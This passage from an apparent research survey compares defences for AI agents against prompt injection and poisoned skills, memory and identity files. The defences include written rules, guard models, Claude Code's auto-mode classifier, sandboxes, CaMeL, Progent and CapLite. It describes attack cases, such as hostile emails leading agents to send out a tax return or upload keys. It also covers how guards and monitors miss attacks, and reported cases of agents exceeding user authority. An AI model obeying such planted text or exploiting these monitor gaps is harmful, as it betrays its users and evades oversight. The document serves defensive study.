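Replacing GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code lowers the attack success rate by 18 percentage points, and moving GLM-5.1 from Codex to Claude Code lowers it by 17. The next table compares these changes with the safety skill and AGENTS.md, with intervals calculated as before.

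| Change | Drop in ASR | 95% interval | Change in completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 instead of GLM-5.1, both in Claude Code | 18.0 points | 9 to 27 | +2.6 points |
| Claude Code instead of Codex, both with GLM-5.1 | 16.8 points | 6 to 28 | +1.3 points |
| Safety skill and AGENTS.md, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 11.7 points | −5 to +29 | −8.3 points |

These figures suggest that the model and the harness matter more than the written rules, and that changing them doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The three intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data can't establish which change helps most. Jin and colleagues tested the rules on 60 of the cases with one model in one harness, and each rate in the comparison comes from a single run.

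The two large differences are also favourable examples from the main table. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex lowers the attack success rate by only 2.7 points, and moving MiniMax-M2.7 from Codex to Claude Code raises it slightly. MiniMax also completes very few tasks in Codex, so its fairly low rate there may be due more to limited ability than to caution.

Liu and colleagues got different results for some of the same systems. In their test, GLM-5.1 had an attack success rate of 18.6% in Codex and 20.9% in Claude Code, so the harness made little difference. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 17.1%, less than four points better than GLM-5.1. Loading the guard skill lowered the rates of four other models by 11 to 21 points, more than the difference from switching harness or model in those comparisons. The systems shared a system prompt about not trusting skills, which may have narrowed the gaps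 between them. The guard skill also benefited from information about the attack categories.

These studies don't settle whether rules add less when the model already resists well. Liu and colleagues ran Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code on the same tasks. Loading the guard lowered the attack success rate by 18 points for DeepSeek, which had started higher, and by 13 for Haiku, but Haiku's rate fell by a larger proportion (65%, against 55%). In Wu and colleagues' test, the group skills written from known attacks lowered the rate by 42 points for DeepSeek V3.2, which had started at 79.0%, but by only four for Nemotron-Nano-9B, a small model with the lowest undefended rate of the six tested (46.4%). Wu and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions less well also apply detailed rules less consistently, so Nemotron's low starting rate may not explain its small drop. These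 studies also tested written defences only on models older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and how much a skill adds to the newer models is unknown.

Jin and colleagues also tested a published set of guardrails for Claude Code that combines code-enforced blocks with scans for secrets and injected text. With GLM-5.1 on the same 60 cases, successful attacks rose from 19 to 20 and completed tasks fell from 20 to 17. The guardrails blocked eight tool calls in six of the cases, mostly recognisable destructive commands. The attack still succeeded in four of those six cases because the agent could cause the harm in another way.

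## What does a second model that checks the agent add?

A guard model runs separately from the agent, so it can block a harmful action even after the agent has started following an attacker's instruction as part of its task. How well this works depends on where in the agent loop the guard runs and what information it receives.

### Where a guard can sit

A guard on **incoming content** checks a web page, email or skill before it enters the agent's context. This is the earliest chance to stop an attack, but the guard has to classify the text without evidence of what the agent would do with it.

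A guard on **proposed actions** checks each tool call before the harness runs it. It can compare the action with the user's request, but it can miss harm spread over several calls, because each call, such as a file read that opens a tax return, may look ordinary.

A guard over the **whole run** receives the request, every action and every result. It has the most evidence, but if it checks only finished runs, the agent has already sent the tax return. Running the guard repeatedly during the task could prevent the harm, though each check requires another model call and uses an incomplete record.

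A guard model trained to check one kind of content can do badly when it checks another. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a layered defence for agents, reports a test with 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. In its strictest configuration, the defence blocked 18 of them. A classifier trained to recognise injected text caused 14 of these blocks because it labelled ordinary actions as injections. The defence blocked none of the 50 when it sent the affected kinds of action to a different check.

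### Cleaning skill files before the agent reads them

Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between a second model and written rules in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*. They tested both against the same 139 pairs of injection and task from the Skill-Inject dataset.

Their "guardian" is a language model instructed to pass on a skill's documentation without any injected instructions. ClawGuard accepts or rejects a whole skill, whereas the guardian tries to remove only the harmful part. The static version rewrites all the skills once, before the session starts. In the dynamic version, the agent requests documentation through an MCP server, and the guardian returns cleaned text each time. The guardian always ran on the same model as the agent.

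Fujinuma and colleagues also added two written defences to Claude Code's system prompt. One was a policy of 48 general rules, and the other was a warning that named the exact action the attacker wanted.

| Defence | ASR, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed | ASR, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tasks completed | ASR, OpenCode with Nemotron 3 Super | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
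| None | 36.0% | 80.0% | 52.5% | 88.0% | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| General policy | 26.6% | 81.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Warning naming the attack | 23.0% | 83.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Dynamic guardian | 12.9% | 82.8% | 2.9% | 83.8% | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Static guardian | 7.2% | 87.0% | 5.0% | 81.0% | 2.9% | 67.0% |

In Claude Code, the general policy stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the dynamic guardian stopped nearly two-thirds. Their attack success rates differed by 14 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 23), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Fujinuma and colleagues argue that a written policy relies on the agent to check its own behaviour after it has read the attacker's text, whereas the guardian removes that text before the agent reads it.

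It is less clear which version of the guardian is better. A detailed breakdown of the dynamic runs in Claude Code lists ten successful attacks in 139, or 7.2%, but the main results give that rate for the static version.

The guardian reduced task completion by four to seven points with DeepSeek and Nemotron. Static rewriting can also damage the skills. It merged each skill's extra documents into the main file, and the PowerPoint skills lost 58% of their text. About half of the rewritten skills still referred to files that no longer existed.

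Fujinuma and colleagues then reworded the attacks, keeping the malicious instruction but translating it or changing how the skill presented it. They used 43 pairs that were especially vulnerable to the new wordings, and counted an attack as successful if any wording worked in at least two of three runs.

| Defence, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Original wording | Any wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
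| None | 55.8% | 81.4% |
| Static guardian | 9.3% | 39.5% |
| Dynamic guardian | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The static guardian checks each file in isolation, so it can't determine whether an instruction to upload work to a backup server is a real requirement. The dynamic guardian also receives the agent's question, which provides some context for what is relevant. The 18.6% may still underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the automated search for new wordings tested them on an agent without a guardian, so none of the attacks were adapted to the guardian.

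The guardian also covers only skills. In the inbox example, the hostile email would reach the agent unfiltered.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with checks by other models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. One is a probe that scans tool results, such as files and web pages, before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an injection, the agent still receives the text, but with a warning to be suspicious of it and keep to the user's request.

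The second layer is a classifier that can block a tool call before the harness carries it out. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results so that planted text can't influence the classifier, and the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't get a call approved. In the inbox example, the classifier would receive the request for a summary, followed by a call that emails the tax return to an outside address, and wouldn't need the hostile email to recognise the mismatch.

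However, the classifier also lacks evidence that could justify an unusual action. If the user tells the agent to deal with the mail and a colleague's email asks for the slides, the classifier can't check whether the colleague asked. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to injection.

Many actions skip the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. The rest go through a quick yes-or-no check that blocks when in doubt. A slower check then reasons about anything the quick one flagged. After a block, the agent can look for another way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user.

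Users can add text to the classifier's prompt to describe which services they trust, what to block and what to allow. They could therefore put a hand-written rule about where tax documents may go in that prompt, away from the email meant to override it. Anthropic gives no figures for how well users' rules work there.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

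### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the original classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the test closest to the inbox example. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

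A false-block rate of 0.4% per call can still affect long jobs. If errors were independent, a job with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). After a false block, the agent usually only has to retry.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates. It used 128 scenarios in which the user's authorisation was deliberately ambiguous, and it didn't test injection. According to a summary of the study, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of those that didn't. One cause was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. People can disagree about what a vague request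 permits, so these rates are weak evidence of how well auto mode would catch a clear violation, such as emailing a tax return to a stranger.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo's artificial attacks got past the old version 12% of the time and the new one 7% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

The same article compares the classifier with human approval. In a coding study, a research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers have less to lose than people working on their own computers, so they may have been less careful. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests in practice, and the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous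 commands that appeared early on and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 requests. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is approving commands without reading them.

### What auto mode adds against injection

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection directly, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models in Claude Code and Codex. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

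| Models and harness | ASR, no approval checks | ASR, automatic review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test can't show how much auto mode adds. The zero is also less certain than it would be with 720 independent attempts per model, because the attempts included repeats of the same scenario. Codex's Auto-review mode is better evidence of what checking can add. It stopped about 69% of the attacks that succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, though OpenAI has since released a new version that could change the result. The tests used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

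Auto mode depends on the user's messages coming from the user. *Ajar* (2026) reports that when the researchers put an instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Trusting the user's input makes sense for a coding tool with one owner, but it would be risky in the OpenClaw group chats, where the harness labelled strangers' messages as the user's.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that his attack gets harmful code past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows a planted instruction.

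### BraveGuard: training a guard on whole runs

Auto mode checks actions one at a time. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained guards to detect harm spread over several steps by classifying complete runs. They created the training data in a repeating cycle.

1. They collected 110 papers on threats to computer-use agents and sorted the threats into 28 risk categories and 32 attack methods.
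2. They turned these into 7,308 tasks, most with three or four steps.
3. They had OpenClaw attempt tasks and recorded the runs, including those in which it refused or failed.
4. They labelled each run safe or unsafe and trained three small guard models on the labels.
5. They tested the guards on runs held back from training, then created more tasks like the ones the guards got wrong.

Repeating the cycle appears to improve accuracy. One guard's accuracy in the final test was 58.3% after training on a fixed list of threats, 74.8% with threats drawn from the papers, and 83.7% with the full method.

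The example task that Feng and colleagues describe splits the theft of login keys into four requests that look like parts of a security audit. It isn't an indirect injection. Their threat list includes indirect injection, but they don't report it separately in their main results.

For the final test, OpenClaw attempted tasks from AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer use, with four different models. In the runs with GPT-5.5, which produced the headline result, seven existing guard models classified an average of 38.79% of runs correctly, while the three BraveGuard models averaged 82.38%. Average recall, the share of unsafe runs that a guard catches, was 20% for the existing guards and 91% for BraveGuard.

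### What the 82% accuracy hides

The published percentages imply 263 GPT-5.5 runs, of which 195 (74.1%) were unsafe. A guard that always answered "unsafe" would therefore have an accuracy of 74.1% without examining anything. Accuracy combines two kinds of correct answer:

> Accuracy = share of unsafe runs × recall + share of safe runs × share of safe runs passed

With BraveGuard's averages, this gives 0.824 = 0.741 × 0.909 + 0.259 × s, where s is the share of safe runs that the guard passed. Solving for s gives about 0.58, so BraveGuard wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe runs. The last column below uses the same calculation.

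| Guard | Accuracy | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.0% | 3.6% | 6% |
| AgentDoG (Qwen version) | 65.0% | 60.5% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 74.1% | 85.1% | 57% |
| BraveGuard, average of three | 82.4% | 90.9% | 42% |
| Always "unsafe" | 74.1% | 100% | 100% |

The 38.79% average for existing guards includes four, out of seven, that caught fewer than 4% of the unsafe runs. Developers train most such guards on chat messages. Llama Guard 3 also did slightly worse than a general written skill in Wu and colleagues' test of harmful coding requests. AgentDoG is a fairer comparison because it was built for agent runs. BraveGuard caught about 30 percentage points more of the unsafe runs than AgentDoG, but also flagged about 20 points more of the safe ones. Averaging the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs passed gives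 about 74% for BraveGuard and 69% for AgentDoG, a much smaller gap than in the headline comparison.

On the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.8% were unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would have beaten BraveGuard's average accuracy of 89.7%.

Results on other benchmarks vary. On ATBench, which has equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, one BraveGuard model classified 86.4% of runs correctly and flagged about 22% of the safe ones. AgentDoG scored slightly higher, at about 87.5%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its training on the same record format. On R-Judge, whose agent records use another format, the same BraveGuard model was only 57.8% accurate and flagged about 80% of the safe records. It might therefore raise many more false alarms outside OpenClaw.

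False alarms matter more on a personal computer, where nearly all runs are safe. Suppose 10 of a user's 1,000 runs are unsafe. At the rates from the GPT-5.5 test, BraveGuard would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 420 safe runs, so about 2% of its alarms would be real. The number of false alarms could be much lower in practice. The safe runs in AgentHazard probably include many in which the agent refused or failed at a harmful task, and these look more suspicious than everyday work.

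Feng and colleagues suggest using the guard to monitor a run in progress, but they tested it on completed runs, so their results don't show how often it would flag a run before the harmful step.

### BraveGuard's separate trial of skills

Feng and colleagues also tested skills as a defence, in a small trial reported in their paper's appendix. They compared plain OpenClaw with two alternatives. The first added shell-safe-exec, a hand-written safety skill from OpenClaw's public registry. The second used AutoSkills, which retrieves reusable skills and adds them to the context while the agent works. They measured "attack performance", where lower is better.

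| Set-up | GPT-5.2, AgentHazard's strongest attacks | Qwen2.5-32B, all of AgentHazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain OpenClaw | 89.73 | 78.98 |
| With shell-safe-exec | 85.51 | 77.63 |
| With AutoSkills | 85.93 | 81.95 |

With GPT-5.2, the hand-written skill lowered the score by 4.2 points. If the score is a percentage of the same 263 tasks, the 95% interval for this reduction runs from about −1 to +10 points, so the skill may have had no effect. With Qwen2.5-32B, AutoSkills made the result worse.

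Feng and colleagues explain that a skill can make an agent better at its task without making it safer. An automatically chosen skill may be too broad or may not suit the risk. They conclude that a defensive skill needs a reliable way to activate when a risk appears, and suggest having a guard model decide when to load it. This would address the problem in the OpenSkillRisk tests, where a guard skill did little unless the agent loaded it first.

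The paper measures skills and guards on different outcomes. The skill trial measures how well attacks work on the agent, while the guard test measures how well a model labels runs that have already happened. A guard with 82% accuracy hasn't prevented 82% of attacks, so that figure can't be meaningfully compared with the skill's 4.2 points. The trials also used different models to run the agent.

A fair comparison would let the guard stop the runs it flags, then count the attacks that still succeed and the legitimate tasks the agent completes. In the best case, where every alarm came early enough to prevent harm, BraveGuard would have reduced the share of unsafe GPT-5.5 runs from 74% to about 7%, but it would also have stopped 42% of the safe runs.

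### ClawKeeper: a skill, a plugin and a watcher in one package

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects OpenClaw with skills, a plugin and a watcher. The skills contain written security rules and scripts that scan the system on a schedule and summarise past activity. The plugin is code inside the harness that checks settings, detects changes to files such as AGENTS.md and logs what the agent does. The watcher is a second OpenClaw agent with no tasks of its own. It receives a live record of the first agent's session and can stop the first agent's run or make it ask the user before continuing.

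Liu, Li and colleagues rank the watcher safest, then the plugin, then the skills. They argue that skills depend on the model following them, and that an attacker could tell the agent to delete them. The plugin's fixed rules miss new kinds of attack. The watcher runs as a separate process, so instructions to the working agent can't uninstall it.

These arguments are reasonable, but the main experiment doesn't test the ranking, because it measures all three protections together. The researchers ran 20 attacks in each of seven categories on OpenClaw with the model GLM-5, and two people judged whether the defence had worked. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks in each category. For prompt injection, it stopped 18 of 20, compared with 13 of 20 for the best of the three other tools tested in that category.

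With 20 cases, a 90% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The comparison has no results for plain OpenClaw, so some of the 18 attacks that failed might have failed without any defence. All the cases were attacks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ClawKeeper interrupts ordinary work.

Only the watcher has separate results. Its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 new attacks and updated its instructions and memory. These results don't isolate the effect of a second model, because the watcher also installs security skills and plugins in the agent it supervises. The plugins supply the watcher's live record of the session, so an attacker who disabled them could leave it with nothing to check.

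Running the watcher on the user's computer takes about as many resources as a second copy of OpenClaw. Running it on a remote server avoids this, but sends the contents of the user's sessions to that server.

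## What changes when code enforces the user's rules?

Claude Code's classifier and ClawKeeper's watcher both use a language model to judge the agent's actions, so both make some errors. A rule enforced by code always returns the same decision for the same tool call. This makes the rule much harder for an attacker to bypass with persuasive wording, but it can only use facts that code can check.

### One rule as text and as code

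Suppose a user doesn't want the agent to email strangers. They could write "Never email anyone I have not named" in a skill. If the skill loads, the model reads the rule along with everything else in the context. It can interpret the rule sensibly, for example by treating "my accountant" as naming someone. But a hostile email can also influence that interpretation, perhaps by claiming that the user approved the address last week.

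The user could instead have code check each call to the tool that sends email. Let N be the set of addresses the user has named, and R(c) the set of recipients of a call c, including anyone copied in. The rule is then

> Allow c only if R(c) ⊆ N

In the inbox example, the user asked only for a summary, so N is empty. The call that emails the tax return has an outside address in R(c), so the code blocks it even if the hostile email has completely deceived the model.

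This guarantee covers only the send tool. An agent with a shell can send a file through another program, and an agent with a browser can upload it to a website. The guarantee also depends on where N comes from. If the code takes N from a contacts file that the agent can edit, one injected instruction can add the attacker's address and another can then send the mail. In the OpenClaw group chats, the harness gave strangers' messages the user's role, so a stranger could name themselves as a recipient.

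The code also can't express everything the sentence means. If the user asks the agent to send the tax return to "my accountant", the request contains no address, so the code has to block the call or ask the user. If the user names a colleague to receive some slides, the code would also let the tax return go to that colleague, because it compares only addresses. A stricter rule could let files from the tax folder go only to the accountant, but it would miss figures the agent copies from the return into the text of a message.

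### When the agent's own files are poisoned

The contacts file is part of an agent's stored state, the files it keeps between sessions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what happens when an attacker gets text into such files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files, and designed 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing out a passport scan or refunding all recent charges. They poisoned one part of the stored state at a time: the memory file, the identity files (which include AGENTS.md and the user's profile) or the skills.

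An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action without asking first. The rates are averages over five runs.

| Model | Nothing poisoned | Memory | Identity files | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
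| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

In one case, the attacker got the agent to record a false habit of issuing refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded the charges without confirmation. In another, the attacker added a web address to the user's profile as a backup location, and the agent later uploaded login keys to it. A rule limiting uploads to destinations the user has named would have failed here if it had relied on that profile. The researchers delivered the poisoning prompts through chat, so the agent may have accepted them more readily than it would have accepted the same text in an email.

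Wang, Tu and colleagues tested three text-only defences on Sonnet 4.5. They added safety facts to the memory file (for example, that refunds are irreversible) and principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside services. They also installed GuardianClaw, a skill with a checklist to go through before any consequential action.

| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing poisoned | Memory | Identity files | Skills |
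| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| GuardianClaw, loaded at the start | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

As in the OpenSkillRisk tests, the skill did little unless something loaded it. Once loaded, it worked well against poisoned memory and identity files, although the test favours it because the checklist warns about soft wording such as "the usual", which the refund attack uses. The researchers also counted any request for confirmation as a successful defence, and didn't test how often the three defences interrupt ordinary work.

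Attacks through poisoned skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The agent runs a skill's scripts without reading them, so a checklist for the model has no effect on what the scripts do. On Opus 4.6 with no defence, malicious scripts succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 3.3% for malicious text in skills.

A fourth measure, file protection, is meant to stop the poisoning itself. It is an instruction in AGENTS.md to show the user any change to the agent's memory or identity files and wait for approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious changes that got into the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The paper reports a reduction of up to 97%. But the share for legitimate changes, such as a new contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

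The models therefore didn't distinguish good updates from bad ones. Fewer good updates may be lost in practice, because an update still waiting for approval counted as blocked, and a real user could approve it. Making the files read-only in code would stop the malicious changes that still got through (16.8% on Sonnet 4.5). But it would block real contacts as well as planted ones, so the user would have to make every change by hand.

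### Allowlists, sandboxes and other ordinary means

Operating systems have long had ways to limit what a program can do, regardless of what it tries to do. The table applies the usual ones to the inbox example.

| Means | What code checks | Effect on the stolen tax return | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowlist of recipients | The address in each send call | Blocks the email | Other ways to send data |
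| Read-only folder | Attempts to change files | None, because the attack only reads the file | Theft |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs a command can reach | Blocks it if the tax folder is outside the sandbox | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Network limit | Which sites and services the agent can contact | None if the agent may use the mail service | Misuse of permitted services |
| Approval prompt | Whether the user says yes | Blocks it if the user notices | Requests approved without reading |

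In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenClaw and three similar agents apply such limits. In May 2026, they tried 16 attacks through malicious skills or chat messages, using the recommended default settings where possible. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. The main tests used an open model that readily follows instructions, so they show what each harness permits but not how often a robust model would carry out the attack.

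| Agent | Sandbox in the test | Successful attacks | Sandbox attacks (of 5) | Messages to strangers | Fetching any web page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | None | 16 of 16 | 5 | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 11 of 16 | 1 | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Nanobot | Switched on for the test | 7 of 15 | 0 | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 7 of 12 | 1 | Not stopped | Not stopped |

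The sandboxes stopped most of the attacks they were meant to stop, such as stealing stored passwords. But no agent prevented unauthorised messages, which are the harm the email rule addresses. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, blocked unapproved websites but still let messages through, probably because they travel over a chat service that the agent has to use. Pirch and colleagues point out that the agent therefore needs limits on which accounts it may contact as well as which servers.

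The three main agents start with different protections. OpenClaw had no sandbox by default in this test. Claude Code starts in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. Codex seems to have a sandbox and approval requests on by default, since Forever Security advises users to leave both on. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents from their study because those agents control their tools and surroundings more tightly.

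When a rule doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the usual fallback is to ask the user for approval. The best evidence on approval prompts is the Anthropic study in which paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If users did no better with emails, they would approve about 86% of the attacks flagged by a rule that requires approval for every unknown recipient. A prompt that names an unfamiliar recipient may be easier to judge than a shell command, but the study didn't test that. The testers also became less careful as requests added up, so each prompt probably protects better when prompts are rare.

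### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before untrusted text can influence it. A request to summarise the morning's mail would go through these steps.

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, has it summarised and returns the result.
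2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs to understand an email, it passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return data.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. A value computed from an email keeps the email's label.
4. Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

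The hostile email can't add a step to the program because the program already exists. If the email misleads the quarantined model, the model can return a false summary but can't send anything. If the user does ask the agent to send something, such as a report to the address in a colleague's email, the interpreter labels the address as coming from an email, and the policy can then require the user's confirmation.

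With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence, and no injection succeeded under CaMeL's definition of an attack. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report these figures from the original CaMeL paper in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They also repeat its warning that information can still leak indirectly, for instance through the errors a program produces.

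A fixed plan works better for summarising text than for carrying out instructions in it. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks, the plan can't be complete until the email has been read. CaMeL then has to ask the user to confirm the resulting actions, which brings back the approval prompt.

### Progent: permissions that shrink without asking

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that Slack messages go only to a particular person. Code then blocks any call that matches no rule.

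A language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change applies automatically when

> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy can remove permissions without approval. If it adds any, either a person decides whether to accept them or a setting automatically accepts or refuses them all. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

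1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack. The model proposes permission to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post there. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the permission to messages to that name. This applies automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes permission to send email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.
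5. With no rule for sending email, the code blocks the forwarding. The agent then posts the summary.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person would see few approval requests. But those requests can be hard to judge. Alice's email at step 2 is a good reason to widen the policy and a stranger's email at step 4 is a bad one, yet both requests come from text the agent has just read.

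Progent also supports permanent rules for all tasks, so a user could restrict email to fixed addresses whatever the model proposes. Without such a rule, protection depends heavily on how well the model writes the policy.

### When a small model writes its own policy

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this with 15 open models, most small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model had to run the agent and write whatever the defence needed, such as Progent's policies or CaMeL's programs.

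Attacks got through Progent on 14 of the 15 models, succeeding in 676 of 13,935 attempts. On Qwen3-32B, one of the two largest models, they succeeded 14.2% of the time. The policies were also too strict in other places, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. In this version, the model updated its policy after each successful call. Xu and colleagues don't describe a user who could refuse to expand the policy, and a careful user who could do so might have stopped some of the attacks.

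CaMeL failed more safely, because a broken program usually does nothing, whereas a bad policy can permit an attack. Only 20 attacks succeeded, but many of the programs didn't run. On one model, 68% of the runs ended without a working program.

Larger models didn't reliably write better policies. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models also obeyed injected instructions more often without a defence, and the policies they wrote didn't offset that tendency.

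### CapLite: rules from tool definitions and the request

In CapLite, code rather than the model derives the rules from each tool's existing definition, which gives the tool's name, description and arguments.

A tool whose name and description start with verbs such as "get" or "search" counts as read-only. One with a verb such as "send" or "pay" counts as a write tool, and code refuses any tool it can't classify. A write tool's "authority" arguments are those that decide whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient, amount or file identifier. They exclude message text, dates and simple options.

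Suppose the user asks the agent to email a summary of the morning's mail to an address they type in.

1. The model receives only the request and the tool definitions, and commits to a list of calls. Here the list contains one email, with the typed address as recipient and a blank for the text. Nothing later can add another write.
2. The model then reads the inbox with read-only tools.
3. If an argument is still blank, code collects possible values from the results. For authority arguments, it keeps only those that also appear in the user's request, and the model picks from what remains.
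4. The model writes the text of the summary.
5. Before the email goes out, code checks that the recipient exactly matches something in the request. A partial match isn't enough, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1.

If G(q) is the set of values stated in the request q, the rule is

> Allow a write only if it was in the original plan and every authority argument is in G(q) or confirmed by the user

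This is close to a general form of the rule "never email anyone I have not named" that also covers payments and deletions. A request for only a summary doesn't include any write action, so the agent can't send anything. A request to email "my accountant" doesn't give an address, so CapLite asks the user to confirm the one it finds.

| Defence, average of 15 models | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | ASR | Tokens per run |
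| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. The design rules out such attacks, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as intended. Xu and colleagues also wrote two attacks specifically against CapLite, and neither succeeded in 272 attempts. Removing parts of CapLite let some attacks through. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the final check, and 53 succeeded when the model could add writes after reading.

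CapLite uses few tokens but greatly reduces utility. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to small models' poor planning. In 43% of the failed ordinary tasks, the planned writes were wrong or missing, while requests for confirmation were the main cause in only 8%. But some of the most capable models lost the most utility. Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 27.8% with CapLite. It can evidently do these tasks when it plans as it goes, so having to commit to every write before reading anything probably causes much of the loss.

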